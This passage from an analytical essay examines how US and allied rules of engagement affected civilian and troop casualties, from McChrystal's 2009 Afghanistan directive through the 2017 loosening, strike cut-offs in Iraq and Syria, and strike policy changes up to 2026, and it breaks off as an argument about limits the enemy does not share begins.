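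The team found that the number of civilians killed or wounded by coalition forces stayed roughly level through 2009 and the first half of 2010. The coalition had more troops by then and was fighting more often, so casualties fell relative to both. Felter and Shapiro report a larger improvement, with casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan forces falling by 28 per cent in the year after McChrystal's orders. The results are compatible because they cover different periods and Felter and Shapiro's total includes casualties caused by Afghan forces.

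### Where the reduction came from

The clearest change was in air strikes, which had caused about 60 per cent of the civilian deaths attributable to US forces between 2007 and mid-2009. The study team found that civilian casualties from air attacks fell by about half between the first six months of 2009 and the same months of 2010. Those from close air support by fixed-wing aircraft fell by 73 per cent, and those from helicopter attacks by 30 per cent. The drop for helicopters was smaller mainly because of one attack on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, which killed 23 civilians and wounded 12. The exact percentages mean little when a single attack can change them that much. The bombing of Garani, for example, may have made the fall look larger by making the 2009 baseline unusually high.

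The targets changed as well. Before mid-2009, most American air attacks that harmed civilians hit residential compounds or places next to them. According to the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*, those attacks killed an average of ten civilians, compared with one for attacks elsewhere. After mid-2009, the air attacks that harmed civilians mostly hit vehicles or individuals. McChrystal had singled out compounds in his directive, and there is no particular reason a general change in the war would have spared houses, so this shift is better evidence of his influence than the overall totals.

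Troops also seem to have relied less on close air support. Marines in southern Afghanistan told the study team that they had grown used to it before they deployed because it was fast and decisive. After the directive, bombing a compound went from their preferred option to their last resort. Pilots more often used smaller munitions or their guns, or flew low over a place as a show of force. A 2013 Washington Times article, devoted mostly to critics of the rules, also reported that the rules had reduced air and artillery strikes. These accounts don't measure how large the change was.

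Even so, the written restriction may not deserve most of the credit. The study team thought McChrystal's directive closely resembled earlier ones, and that the biggest difference may have been the attention he gave it. McChrystal told the team that officers received so many directives that he had to "hammer it constantly" before they believed he was serious. He made other changes at the same time. *Recounting the Dead*, an analysis of civilian casualties caused by ISAF, lists the stricter rules alongside closer civilian-military cooperation and a build-up of Afghan forces.

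The figures from before and after July 2009 reflect everything that McChrystal changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the directive's text. If his attention to civilian deaths mattered most, a successor could have undone much of the benefit without changing the directive, by no longer asking about those deaths.

### Harm that continued or grew

Casualties from air attacks fell, but those from ground fire and escalation of force rose. Escalation of force is the military's term for the series of warnings, followed if necessary by shots, that soldiers use when, for example, a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down. By the first half of 2010, it had become the largest cause of civilian casualties inflicted by ISAF. The study team examined 43 such incidents from January to May 2010 and found that people had shown clear hostile intent at the outset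 in only four. In a number of the others, Afghans had not understood what the soldiers wanted them to do.

Part of this increase probably came from having more troops on more patrols, but ISAF's order to ground troops to stop firing warning shots may also have contributed. Its southern headquarters believed that this restriction had led to more civilian casualties, because soldiers had fewer options left before they fired to kill.

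Felter and Shapiro raise a larger doubt about the benefit to civilians. Limits on firepower also protected the Taliban, and they think this probably contributed to a dramatic rise in total civilian deaths that year, since insurgents caused most of them. Their ratios imply that a small increase in fighting would cancel the gain. At the old rates, 1,000 combat incidents would produce about 190 civilian casualties, 40 from ISAF and 150 from insurgents. Halving ISAF's rate lowers the total to 170. If fighters who escaped an air strike caused another 120 incidents, the total would return to about 190.

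Nobody has measured how many incidents the restrictions caused, if any. Fighting in Afghanistan increased in the summer of 2009, but it usually did in summer, and thousands of American reinforcements were also arriving.

ISAF continued to kill fewer civilians in later years. *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (Kolenda, 2016) puts the reduction at 69 per cent by 2012. It appears to start from the 828 deaths in 2008 that the United Nations attributed to international and Afghan forces together, so ISAF's reduction may have been smaller. Its figure of a 41 per cent fall from 2010 to 2012 avoids this problem. Civilian casualties from all causes kept rising until 2014, mainly because of insurgents.

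### Whether civilian deaths led to more attacks

McChrystal's argument to his soldiers also depended on the claim that killing fewer civilians would eventually mean fewer attacks on ISAF. This is difficult to test because most of the civilians ISAF killed were in places with heavy fighting. A district with heavy fighting one month will probably have heavy fighting the next, whether or not any civilians die.

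Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro (2010) tried to avoid this problem in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, by matching districts where violence had followed similar trends. Suppose two districts each have ten attacks in one period, twelve in the next and fourteen in the third. ISAF then kills civilians in one of them. If that district has twenty attacks in the next period and the other has sixteen, the civilian deaths are a plausible cause of the difference.

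They estimated that a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. They found no similar effect from incidents elsewhere in the country, and no immediate effect, so they thought local people were taking revenge. An April 2010 study by Felter's advisory team at ISAF found that the increase lasted 14 weeks. Attacks on ISAF also rose after insurgents harmed civilians, but by much less.

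Matching can only account for differences already visible in past violence. If ISAF was about to begin an offensive in one of two matched districts, its troops would be more likely both to kill civilians there and to come under attack in the following weeks. The two districts would have looked the same beforehand, so the method would wrongly attribute attacks provoked by the offensive to the civilian deaths.

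The effect also seems to differ between wars. The 2010 paper found no comparable reaction in Iraq, but later work summarised by Felter and Shapiro found a brief one. A typical incident caused by the coalition led to about two extra attacks in an average district over the next two weeks, and about 1.6 fewer tips from the public in the province over the next week. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* also reports that Iraqis gave less information after government forces killed civilians and more after insurgents did. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, found that people in Afghanistan gave intelligence to the security forces after insurgents harmed civilians.

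These results make McChrystal's theory more believable, but they do not measure the effect of his directive. Condra and his colleagues estimated the effect of harming civilians. To estimate the effect of the rules, they would also have needed to know how many incidents the rules prevented and how many attacks came from fighters the rules allowed to escape. Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* (2010) nevertheless presented their working paper as evidence that his restraints had reduced insurgent attacks.

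### American deaths in 2008, 2010 and 2011

Critics argued that the restrictions killed soldiers in two ways. Troops under fire might get air support too late or not at all, and insurgents who escaped could fight again or plant bombs. One critic told The Washington Times that it was no coincidence that casualties more than doubled between January 2009 and August 2010. That period begins six months before the directive, so the directive cannot have caused all of the rise.

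PBS NewsHour's *The Struggle Over Rules of Engagement in Afghanistan* reported a record 60 American deaths in June 2010, along with soldiers' complaints that they had fewer ways to respond to danger. Many more Americans were in Afghanistan by then, so the death count alone doesn't show how the risk to each soldier had changed. Round figures from The Washington Times allow a rough estimate of that risk.

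| Year | American deaths | American troops | Deaths per 1,000 troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about 166 | 40,000 | 4.2 |
| 2010 | 499 | 85,000 | 5.9 |
| 2011 | 419 | 100,000 | 4.2 |

Deaths tripled between 2008 and 2010, but deaths per 1,000 troops rose by only about 40 per cent. If the rate had stayed at its 2008 level, a force of 85,000 would have lost about 353 people. The larger force therefore accounts for roughly 187 of the 333 additional deaths. The restrictions could have caused some of the remaining 146, but so could anything else that made the war more dangerous for each soldier.

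These figures are too rough to support a conclusion that depends on a difference of a few tenths. The newspaper took its death counts from icasualties.org, an independent website, not official records. It said only that deaths tripled from 2008 to 2010, so the 2008 count is a third of the 499 deaths in 2010. The size of the force also changed during each year. If the United States averaged 35,000 troops in Afghanistan in 2008, that year's rate would be 4.8 deaths per 1,000 troops, and the rate would have risen by about a quarter by 2010.

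### The move into Helmand and Kandahar

Many of the reinforcements went to Taliban strongholds in the south, where any soldier was more likely to die. James Russell of the Naval Postgraduate School, who had done research in Afghanistan, thought operations in Helmand were the main reason for the increase in casualties. He told The Washington Times that troops had gone looking for the enemy "in the ground he controlled".

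Moving troops in this way can raise the average death rate even if no place becomes more dangerous. Suppose 30,000 soldiers serve in quiet provinces, where two in every thousand die each year, and 10,000 serve in strongholds, where ten in every thousand die. The army loses 160 people a year, or 4.0 per 1,000. It then sends 15,000 more soldiers to the quiet provinces and 30,000 more to the strongholds. If the risk in each place stays the same, it now loses 490 people a year, or 5.8 per 1,000. This example is invented and involves no change in the rules of engagement, but the result is close to the real change between 2008 and 2010.

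The example shows only that the move south could by itself explain the rise. The directive took effect during the same months, so it could still have caused some of the increase. American forces were also carrying out more raids, and the Taliban were planting more homemade bombs, which killed more NATO troops than any other weapon.

By 2011 the casualty rate was back to about its 2008 level, although Petraeus had kept strict limits on bombing. If ISAF's own limits had been the main cause of the deaths in 2010, the rate should have stayed high while they remained in force. Kolenda notes that ISAF had by then made significant gains in former strongholds such as Kandahar and Helmand, so the most dangerous phase of the campaign may have passed.

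Critics could also point to Petraeus's August 2010 ban on added restrictions. If the ban got platoons air support more quickly, it may have saved lives in 2011. In that case, some of the deaths in 2010 would have been due to restrictions that cautious officers had added, and ISAF could have prevented those deaths without giving up McChrystal's policy.

### Deaths in ground fighting

Kolenda uses a narrower measure, deaths in ground fighting per deployed American soldier, calculated from data in the Brookings Institution's Afghanistan Index. He reasons that troops are most likely to call for air strikes and artillery in self-defence during a firefight. If the restrictions were killing soldiers, deaths in firefights should have risen and stayed high. Instead, the rate was 7 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2006, the year before ISAF's first tactical directive. It fell by 26 per cent between 2010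 and 2011, and in 2012 it was still 22 per cent lower than in 2010.

He acknowledges a "significant spike" that began in 2009, and says the most likely cause was newly arrived forces fighting their way into Helmand, Kandahar and Wardak. This is plausible, but his comparison of 2006 with 2012 cannot confirm it. The comparison leaves out the years that critics complained about, so it would not detect a restriction that led to soldiers' deaths for 18 months and then did no further harm.

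Kolenda's measure also leaves out deaths from roadside bombs. This makes sense for testing whether troops died because air support was refused or delayed. But critics also worried that an insurgent who got away would bury a bomb the following week, and the figures for ground fighting would not include his victims. Deaths can also fall because helicopters get wounded soldiers to surgeons more quickly, even if firefights remain as dangerous as before.

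*The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016) concludes "with high confidence" that ISAF's reforms did not undermine force protection. It draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including former commanders and officials who had been responsible for the strategy. Kolenda and Reid had helped design the reforms they were judging. Kolenda drafted McChrystal's 2009 assessment of the war and advised three ISAF commanders. Reid, then at Human Rights Watch, worked with him and McChrystal's staff on recommendations for protecting civilians.

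Their involvement is mainly a reason to be wary of the choices that required judgement, such as which years to compare and how to explain the spike. It doesn't make the death rates wrong, since anyone can repeat the calculation with the same index. The rates are good evidence against a large and lasting increase in deaths, but much weaker evidence that the restrictions caused no deaths.

Soldiers' accounts to the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* are consistent with the restrictions having done real but limited harm to troops. Most ground troops expected to get air support if they needed it, but worried that it would come too late. Marine units in the south said that the directive had stopped them from firing when they wanted to, but not when they needed to. The study could not survey troops systematically, or include accounts from those killed while waiting for support. A delay of a few minutes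 could easily kill someone without visibly changing a national average.

### What it would take to isolate the rules

A convincing study would compare similar firefights under different restrictions. Such a comparison could have been possible because only some units operated under conditions that subordinate commanders had added to McChrystal's directive, and Petraeus restricted those conditions in August 2010. A researcher would need to know which commanders had added conditions, where their units were fighting, and how long each request for support had taken. The study could then compare units in the same district before and after August 2010, so that the move into Helmand would not distort the result.

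Neither Kolenda nor the critics made such a comparison. Russell said he knew of no way to gather evidence linking the rules to casualties. Later statistical researchers, such as Wright and colleagues, have studied how civilians respond to violence rather than the risk to soldiers. There still appears to be no reliable estimate of how many soldiers died or survived because of the restrictions.

During the war, the evidence was even more one-sided. The number of Americans killed each month was public almost immediately, so anyone could compare deaths before and after the directive. Kolenda did not publish his rates for ground fighting until 2016. When Congress questioned Petraeus about the rules in 2010, he could not show that the restriction was safe for his troops. To defend it, he had to ask soldiers and their families to trust that its benefits, which nobody had yet measured, outweighed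 the harm they could see.

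## How US strike rules were loosened in 2017 and changed again up to 2026

After ISAF's mission ended in December 2014, the smaller American force that stayed in Afghanistan mainly trained and advised Afghan troops, and could strike the Taliban only in limited circumstances. President Obama expanded its authority to strike in June 2016, but most strikes still required friendly troops to be close to the enemy. The Trump administration dropped that requirement in 2017, and the Secretary of Defense told Congress he had done so. This made the change more clearly a loosening than Petraeus's 2010 revision, whose effect was debatable.

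### The end of the proximity requirement

In a speech on 21 August 2017, President Trump promised to "lift restrictions and expand authorities" for American forces in Afghanistan. Six weeks later, Military Times reported, Defense Secretary James Mattis told two congressional committees that the White House had given him a free hand to rewrite the rules of engagement. He said he had removed the *proximity requirement*, which allowed American air strikes on the Taliban only when Taliban fighters were near Afghan or US-advised forces. Under the old rule, he said, "we have to basically be in contact with that enemy".

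Suppose a drone crew finds forty Taliban fighters at a training camp 20 kilometres from the nearest Afghan army post. Under the old rule, the crew could report the camp but normally could not strike it. If the fighters later attacked the post, American aircraft could bomb them, but by then they might be shooting from a village. After the change, General John Nicholson, the American commander in Afghanistan, could approve a strike on the camp.

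Mattis also sent American and allied advisers to lower-level Afghan units. General Joseph Dunford, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Afghan troops needed American advisers to call in American aircraft. Those advisers had been at the highest headquarters rather than with the brigades and battalions that did most of the fighting. A battalion under attack might therefore have met the requirement for proximity to the enemy but had nobody who could request a strike.

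Both changes made air strikes more common. Dropping the proximity requirement let American aircraft attack Taliban fighters far from any battle, and moving the advisers brought those aircraft into more of the battles already under way.

Mattis's reason was that the restrictions "did not allow us to employ the air power fully". He also argued that Afghan units with advisers won and those without often did not. That comparison is weak evidence for the advisers' effect, because the units with advisers included Afghan special forces, who would probably have fought better anyway.

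The complaint had changed since 2010, when McChrystal's critics said that his directive was getting American soldiers killed. Mattis and Dunford mainly said that the rules were keeping Afghan forces from winning. According to Military Times, many senior officials in Washington had been calling for looser rules for several years. Obama had partly given way in 2016, but the proximity requirement ended only after a president who had campaigned against restrictions took office. Wartime pressure and the change of president both plausibly contributed, and the testimony doesn't show which mattered more.

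A legal analysis in Just Security found nothing unlawful in the change. The law of war requires an attacker to make a reasonable judgement that a target is lawful, but the target doesn't have to be near friendly troops. The proximity requirement therefore went beyond what the law required, and the analysis suggested it had given the Taliban "an unjustified windfall of protection".

The same analysis accepted that civilians might face more danger, but noted that the old rule was also risky because it confined strikes to moments of contact with the enemy, when urgency makes mistakes more likely. The author expected commanders to compensate by taking more care over other precautions, such as identifying targets. Mattis told Congress that he did not want a "laissez-faire use of fire support".

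The testimony shows when the public learned of the change but doesn't establish when it took effect. Human Rights Watch's *Trump's Afghanistan Speech Ignores Civilian Harm* notes that Trump was already claiming in August to have lifted restrictions. The uncertain start date makes it harder to match the new rules to the casualty figures.

### Civilian deaths from air strikes, 2016 to 2019

The best-known estimate of the harm to civilians comes from Crawford (2020), *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020*, a paper for the Costs of War project at Brown University. Crawford blamed the relaxed rules for a "massive increase in civilian casualties". Two of her figures, a rise of 330 per cent and a rise of 95 per cent, measure different things, so they do not contradict each other.

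The 330 per cent figure compares two single years, 2016 and 2019, and counts only deaths from air strikes by US-led forces. International air strikes killed 546 civilians in 2019, according to the *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* by UNAMA, the United Nations mission. A 330 per cent rise to 546 implies about 127 deaths in 2016.

The 95 per cent figure is the rise in the average number of civilians killed each year by American and Afghan government forces, on the ground and from the air. In Crawford's paper, that average was 582 for 2007 to 2016 and 1,134 for 2017 to 2019. The project's summary page describes the 95 per cent as a rise in deaths from US and allied air strikes, which does not match the paper.

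The figures also differ because they use different baselines. In 2016 the United States had few troops in Afghanistan and used relatively little air power there, so almost any return to heavier bombing would have produced a large percentage increase. The ten-year average includes 2008, when air strikes killed hundreds of civilians. The 330 per cent figure is the better guide to how much American bombing changed under Trump, but it exaggerates the contrast with the war as a whole.

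Some accounts of 2019 give a total of 700 civilians killed by air strikes, but not all of them died in American attacks. UNAMA attributed 113 of the deaths to the Afghan Air Force and the rest to international forces, except for 41 for which it could not determine which pro-government force was responsible. The deaths attributed to international forces were almost certainly caused by American strikes, because The Defense Post notes that no other foreign force was known to be carrying out air strikes.

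The Afghan Air Force killed 118 civilians in 2018 and did not contribute to the rise in deaths the following year. But Crawford found that it killed more civilians during the talks between the Afghan government and the Taliban, which began in 2020, than at any earlier point in its history.

The US military rejected Crawford's study as "one-sided" and said that she had relied on disputed data and ignored the civilians harmed by the Taliban and Islamic State, according to *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties* (Gul, 2020). The complaint about the data matters more, because counting the civilians harmed by insurgents would not change the increase she found in deaths from American bombs.

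One known disagreement is about who counts as a civilian. The UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) verified casualties from strikes on people who processed illegal drugs, drove taxis for Taliban fighters or collected religious donations in areas the Taliban controlled. UNAMA regards such people as civilians unless they take a direct part in fighting, and says deliberate attacks on them break the law of war. It also says the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual permits these strikes. Trump had promised in August 2017 to target "criminal networks" as well as terrorists. If UNAMA was right about the law, some of what the administration presented as lifting unnecessary restrictions allowed unlawful attacks.

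### More strikes or deadlier strikes

The number of civilian deaths per munition released can show whether US strikes became more dangerous to civilians or merely more frequent. US Air Forces Central Command reported that US aircraft released 1,337 bombs, missiles and other munitions in 2016, 7,362 in 2018 and 7,423 in 2019.

| Year | Civilians killed by international air strikes | Munitions released by US aircraft | Deaths per 100 munitions |
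|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 127 | 1,337 | 9.5 |
| 2018 | 381 | 7,362 | 5.2 |
| 2019 | 546 | 7,423 | 7.4 |

Between 2016 and 2019, the number of munitions used grew more than fivefold, and civilian deaths grew slightly more than fourfold. If each munition had killed as many civilians on average as in 2016, the bombing in 2019 would have killed about 705. The increase in bombing therefore more than accounts for the increase in deaths over the whole period.

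This is roughly what one would expect if many of the additional strikes hit targets like those Mattis had described, such as training camps away from villages. But a crew may drop several munitions on one target, so deaths per munition are not the same as deaths per strike. Investigators also find it harder to confirm deaths in remote districts under Taliban control, so the real fall in the death rate may have been smaller than the recorded one.

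The increase in civilian deaths from 2018 to 2019 had a different cause. US aircraft released only 1 per cent more munitions, but their strikes killed 43 per cent more civilians. The number of people injured by international air strikes fell from 263 to 209, so a larger share of the casualties died. The rule that Mattis dropped in 2017 was absent in both years, so its removal cannot by itself explain the increase.

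The timing of the earlier increase doesn't fit neatly either. The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation, reported UN figures showing 466 civilians killed or injured from the air in the first nine months of 2017, 52 per cent more than in the same months of 2016. For the whole year, UNAMA counted 631, an increase of only 7 per cent. These figures imply about 165 casualties in the last three months of 2017, down from roughly 280 in the same months of 2016.

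Air-strike casualties therefore rose before Mattis's testimony and fell in the next quarter. The fall may mean little, because a single battle near Kunduz in November 2016 had inflated the earlier figure and the UN mission sometimes revises its counts. But casualties did not surge immediately when the new rules became public, and the large increase came in 2018. Clark describes that year's air-strike casualties as the highest on record up to then, and attributes them mainly to international forces, in *Record Numbers of Civilian Casualties Overall, from Suicide Attacks and Air Strikes*.

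Diplomacy may also have contributed to the heavier bombing, which the looser rules made possible but did not require. According to UNAMA, violence in 2019 rose and fell with the US-Taliban negotiations in Doha. International forces carried out an intense air campaign in the first half of the year. The United States suspended the talks on 7 September, and that month its aircraft released 948 munitions, the most in any month since 2010. Crawford also thought that all sides had escalated to gain leverage.

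Some of the deadliest strikes would probably have been allowed under the old rule. In January 2019, Afghan and international troops came under fire from a house in Sangin district, Helmand. American aircraft struck the house twice. The first strike brought a roof down on a sleeping family, and the second hit the part of the house they had fled to. Fifteen civilians died, ten of them children. In March, a strike in Kunduz, reportedly carried out to defend troops on the ground, killed 13 civilians, including ten children.

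In both cases friendly troops were apparently close to the enemy, so the proximity requirement would not have stopped the pilots. Placing advisers with more Afghan units may have contributed more to deaths like these, because it gave more troops in combat access to American aircraft. Nobody has published how many of the 546 deaths in 2019 came from strikes near friendly forces and how many came from strikes that only the new rules allowed.

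### The civilian casualty cut-off in Iraq and Syria

The war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria involved another kind of restriction, a cut-off for expected civilian casualties. A strike above the cut-off can go ahead if a higher authority approves it, and one below it must still pass the legal test of proportionality.

Suppose a headquarters receives eight strike proposals in one day, and planners expect them to kill 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 14 and 40 civilians. With a cut-off of zero, the commander can approve the first two and must send the other six to a superior. If the cut-off rises to ten, he can approve six himself and refers only the last two. The targets, aircraft and weapons are the same, but four strikes with a combined expected toll of 19 civilians no longer need a superior's approval. Under the lower cut-off, some of those strikes would have lapsed because the target left while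 the request was waiting.

Militaries have made public few of the numbers of expected civilian deaths at which a strike needs higher approval. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a study of AI models in simulated conflicts, gives two. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. In Afghanistan in 2008, the figure for strikes in urban areas was reportedly 35. Drinkall took both numbers from a 2014 article by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who relied on leaked documents and press accounts. Drinkall also warns against reading a change in the number as a change in moral principles, because commanders set it for a particular place, period and mission.

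Even so, a cut-off is the easiest restriction in this history to change. An official with the necessary authority can loosen it by replacing one number with another, and people outside the military may never learn of it. To rewrite McChrystal's directive, a general had to find new wording for compounds, self-defence and the duties of subordinates.

The Obama administration had already used this flexibility. USA Today reported in April 2016 that commanders fighting Islamic State could approve strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians in certain areas. In a memorandum on 28 January 2017, eight days after taking office, Trump asked the Pentagon for a new plan against Islamic State. The plan was to include recommended changes to any restrictions that went beyond international law, and he did not single out a particular rule that had caused trouble.

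Two days earlier, The Washington Times (2017) had reported that advisers close to Mattis were considering letting commanders authorise strikes expected to kill more civilians than the existing limit allowed. One Pentagon official told the newspaper the department was not working on such a change but might later. The American ground commander in Iraq, Major General Joseph Martin, said his orders had not changed since the inauguration.

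By late March, the coalition was investigating reports that air strikes in Mosul, Iraq, had killed up to 200 civilians. The Washington Times (2017) reported that coalition aircraft had dropped more than 7,000 bombs in January and February, up from just under 5,700 in the previous two months. Alleged incidents of civilian harm in Iraq and Syria had risen from 12 in December to 27 in January. U.S. Central Command denied that the rules had changed. Hal Brands, a former Pentagon adviser, said Trump's team had "opened the aperture" by signalling that it would accept more risk.

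Both statements could be true. If the cut-off stays at ten but the officers who review larger strikes become more willing to approve them, civilians face more danger under the same written rule. The fighting had also moved into the dense western half of Mosul, which would have led to more civilian deaths under any rules. The reports from early 2017 show that officials considered raising the cut-off, but they don't establish that anyone did.

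A cut-off also protects only civilians whom planners expect to harm. In the 2019 Sangin strike, the troops on the ground never believed there were civilians in the house. Their estimate would have been zero, so even the strictest cut-off would have allowed the strike. Similarly, American investigators found that the deadliest strike in Mosul, in March 2017, killed more than 100 civilians sheltering in a building, and that the planners had not known they were there.

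### Strikes outside war zones, 2013 to 2025

Presidents themselves set the restrictions on strikes in countries such as Yemen and Somalia, where the United States attacked suspected terrorists without fighting a conventional war. The restrictions changed four times in twelve years, so they provide the clearest before-and-after record of American strike policy.

Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance of May 2013 required "near certainty" that the intended target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Senior officials from several agencies reviewed proposed operations. The guidance did not cover "areas of active hostilities", a category that then included Afghanistan. In early 2017, Trump loosened the policy without changing its text by reclassifying parts of Yemen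 and Somalia as areas of active hostilities, where the 2013 standards did not apply.

In October 2017 Trump replaced the guidance altogether. The new rules dropped the requirement that each target pose an imminent threat to Americans. They also let commanders work under plans approved in advance for each country, so senior officials no longer had to review individual strikes. The general standard was still near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, but Biden's officials later found that some country plans had applied it only to women and children and had accepted less certainty for men.

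President Biden suspended these rules on taking office in January 2021 and required White House approval for most such strikes. His October 2022 guidance again required near certainty that a strike would not harm any civilians. It also generally required the President to approve each person targeted, with exceptions for self-defence. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed a directive reversing much of this. The directive gave commanders more freedom to order air strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields, and widened the range of people they could target.

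The direction of these changes depended on the president. Obama and Biden tightened the rules, and Trump loosened them twice. If wartime pressure had been the main cause, the rules would probably have loosened after setbacks against al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda, whichever party was in power. This pattern is better evidence that restrictions are fragile when one official can change them than that war itself erodes them.

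This history is also evidence that loosened rules are not always permanent. Biden restored most of Obama's standards five years after Trump replaced them. Biden's rules were just as easy to change, which allowed their reversal in 2025.

### Civilian-harm offices, military lawyers and the Iran war

The Biden administration also tried to change how the military applied its rules in conventional wars. In August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. A year later, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin published a plan to place specialists in civilian harm at military headquarters and set up a centre for research and training. Neither step put any target off limits. The specialists were meant to notice civilians whom planners might otherwise miss, which a cut-off cannot help with.

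Hegseth instead closed Pentagon offices that worked to prevent and respond to civilian harm and fired the top lawyers of the military services, according to The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran*. He said in February 2025 that he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls this a deliberate and systematic weakening of the safeguards meant to keep American forces within the law of war.

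These cuts left the rules unchanged, but they could still have an effect similar to loosening them. McChrystal had to keep pressing his officers about civilian deaths, and a commander without specialists or confident lawyers on his staff will have fewer people to raise the subject.

Hegseth also attacked the rules of engagement in a speech to generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, in September 2025, promising to do away with rules he called politically correct and overbearing. He promised "no stupid rules of engagement" on 2 March 2026, at what PBS News described as the administration's first briefing since the United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran two days earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his reason: "We fight to win, and we don't waste time or lives." He also contrasted the United States with allies who "wring their hands and clutch their pearls" about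 the use of force.

*Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) points out that rules of engagement are a formal control system, so Hegseth's remark cannot have meant that American forces had none. He said that they had "maximum authorities", which suggests that he had removed restrictions beyond what the law requires or moved approval to lower levels of command. But he did not say which restrictions, so his remark is much weaker evidence than Mattis's testimony, which identified a specific rule.

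The New York Times reported that he boasted about the rules in the first days of the war, when little was known about a strike on a school in Iran, and softened his language as more facts emerged. Outrage over civilian deaths can evidently still affect what a defence secretary says, but it is unknown whether it affected the orders.

### Restrictions tightened or kept during war

Commanders have also tightened restrictions during wars, usually after their forces killed civilians. In June 2012, an air strike in Afghanistan's Logar province killed 18 civilians who had gathered for a wedding. General John Allen, who commanded ISAF, apologised in person and ordered his troops not to bomb homes except in self-defence when they had no other option. His order built on restrictions that McChrystal had introduced and Petraeus had kept.

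In 2013, President Karzai banned Afghan forces from requesting air strikes in residential areas. Dunford, then ISAF's commander, accepted the ban, though he could have objected that it would endanger Afghan troops, who were taking over more of the fighting and had few aircraft of their own. The restriction came from the government whose country ISAF was defending, and ignoring it would have damaged a relationship the coalition needed. In 2017, Dunford sat beside Mattis and explained why Afghan battalions should get more American air support. His views may not have changed much, since each time he was carrying out a policy that a president had chosen.

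Karzai's ban applied only to Afghan forces, so foreign troops could still call for aircraft under their own rules. It also came as ISAF was handing over the fighting, when giving up some air strikes was a smaller sacrifice for the coalition than it would have been in 2010.

The African Union's force in Somalia adopted its restrictions during a harder fight. In 2009 and 2010, the Islamist group al-Shabaab fired mortars from crowded parts of the capital, Mogadishu, including the Bakara market. African Union troops often fired back with mortars and artillery, which killed civilians and turned residents against them. In 2011, while still fighting for the city, the force adopted a policy on indirect fire, meaning shelling aimed at targets that the gunners cannot see. It put some areas off limits and gave senior officers more control over when troops could shell, so soldiers who came under mortar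 fire from the market had to find another way to respond.

Al-Shabaab withdrew from most of Mogadishu that August. The withdrawal shows that the African Union force could limit its heaviest weapons and still gain ground against an enemy that accepted no such limits. It does not prove that the restriction helped, because a famine, disputes among al-Shabaab's leaders and the force's ground offensive all contributed. How far the troops obeyed the restriction is less certain, and human rights investigators continued to accuse them of indiscriminate shelling.

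In all of these cases, commanders or governments had come to see civilian deaths as a danger to the campaign. ISAF needed Karzai's cooperation, and the African Union force needed the people of Mogadishu to tolerate it. In 2017, by contrast, Mattis and Dunford described the Afghan army's battlefield losses as the main danger, and they removed the restrictions they thought were holding it back. Commanders seem more likely to keep a restriction when they believe it helps them win.

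This table lists the main changes since 2009 whose dates are public. It probably omits many others, especially changes to cut-offs, because armed forces seldom announce them.

| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | ISAF limits air strikes on Afghan homes | Tighter | Keep the population's support |
| August 2010 | ISAF keeps the limits but stops subordinates from adding their own | Mixed | Clear up misperceptions and support troops in trouble |
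| 2011 | African Union force in Somalia restricts mortar and artillery fire | Tighter | Reduce civilian deaths and regain public support |
| June 2012 | ISAF restricts the bombing of homes further | Tighter | Civilian deaths in Logar |
| February 2013 | Karzai bars Afghan forces from requesting air strikes in residential areas, and ISAF accepts | Tighter | Ten civilian deaths in one strike |
| May 2013 | Obama sets standards for strikes outside war zones | Tighter | Protect civilians and keep strikes legitimate |
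| April 2016 (reported) | Commanders may approve strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians in parts of Iraq and Syria | Looser | Attack more Islamic State targets |
| June 2016 | Obama allows more air support for Afghan troops | Looser | Help Afghan forces against the Taliban |
| By October 2017 | Mattis ends the proximity requirement and moves advisers to lower-level Afghan units | Looser | Use air power fully and help Afghan units win |
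| October 2017 | Trump replaces the 2013 guidance | Looser | Give commanders more flexibility |
| August 2022 | Austin creates new posts and a centre for preventing civilian harm | More safeguards, same rules | Learn from past civilian deaths |
| October 2022 | Biden restores most of the 2013 standards | Tighter | Protect civilians and strengthen oversight |
| February 2025 (reported) | Hegseth eases limits on strikes outside war zones | Looser | Give commanders more freedom |
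| 2025 | Hegseth fires senior military lawyers and closes civilian-harm offices | Fewer safeguards, same rules | Remove obstacles to commanders |
| March 2026 | Hegseth announces "maximum authorities" in the war with Iran | Apparently looser, details secret | Win without wasting time or lives |

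## The argument that limits the enemy does not share are unaffordable

When Mattis dropped the proximity requirement in 2017, the Taliban had no similar rule to give up. People who want to loosen a restriction often argue that a limit the enemy doesn't share helps the enemy. *The End of Reciprocity*, Osiel's 2009 book about how the United States should treat members of al-Qaeda, cites a survey on interrogation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. More than half of Americans found it convincing that "we cannot afford to tie our hands" by ruling out any method of getting information.

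### The steps of the argument

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The enemy ignores the limit.
2. Keeping the limit costs lives or battles.
3. Nothing gained by keeping it offsets that cost.
4. A side need not bear such a cost alone.
5. So the limit should go.

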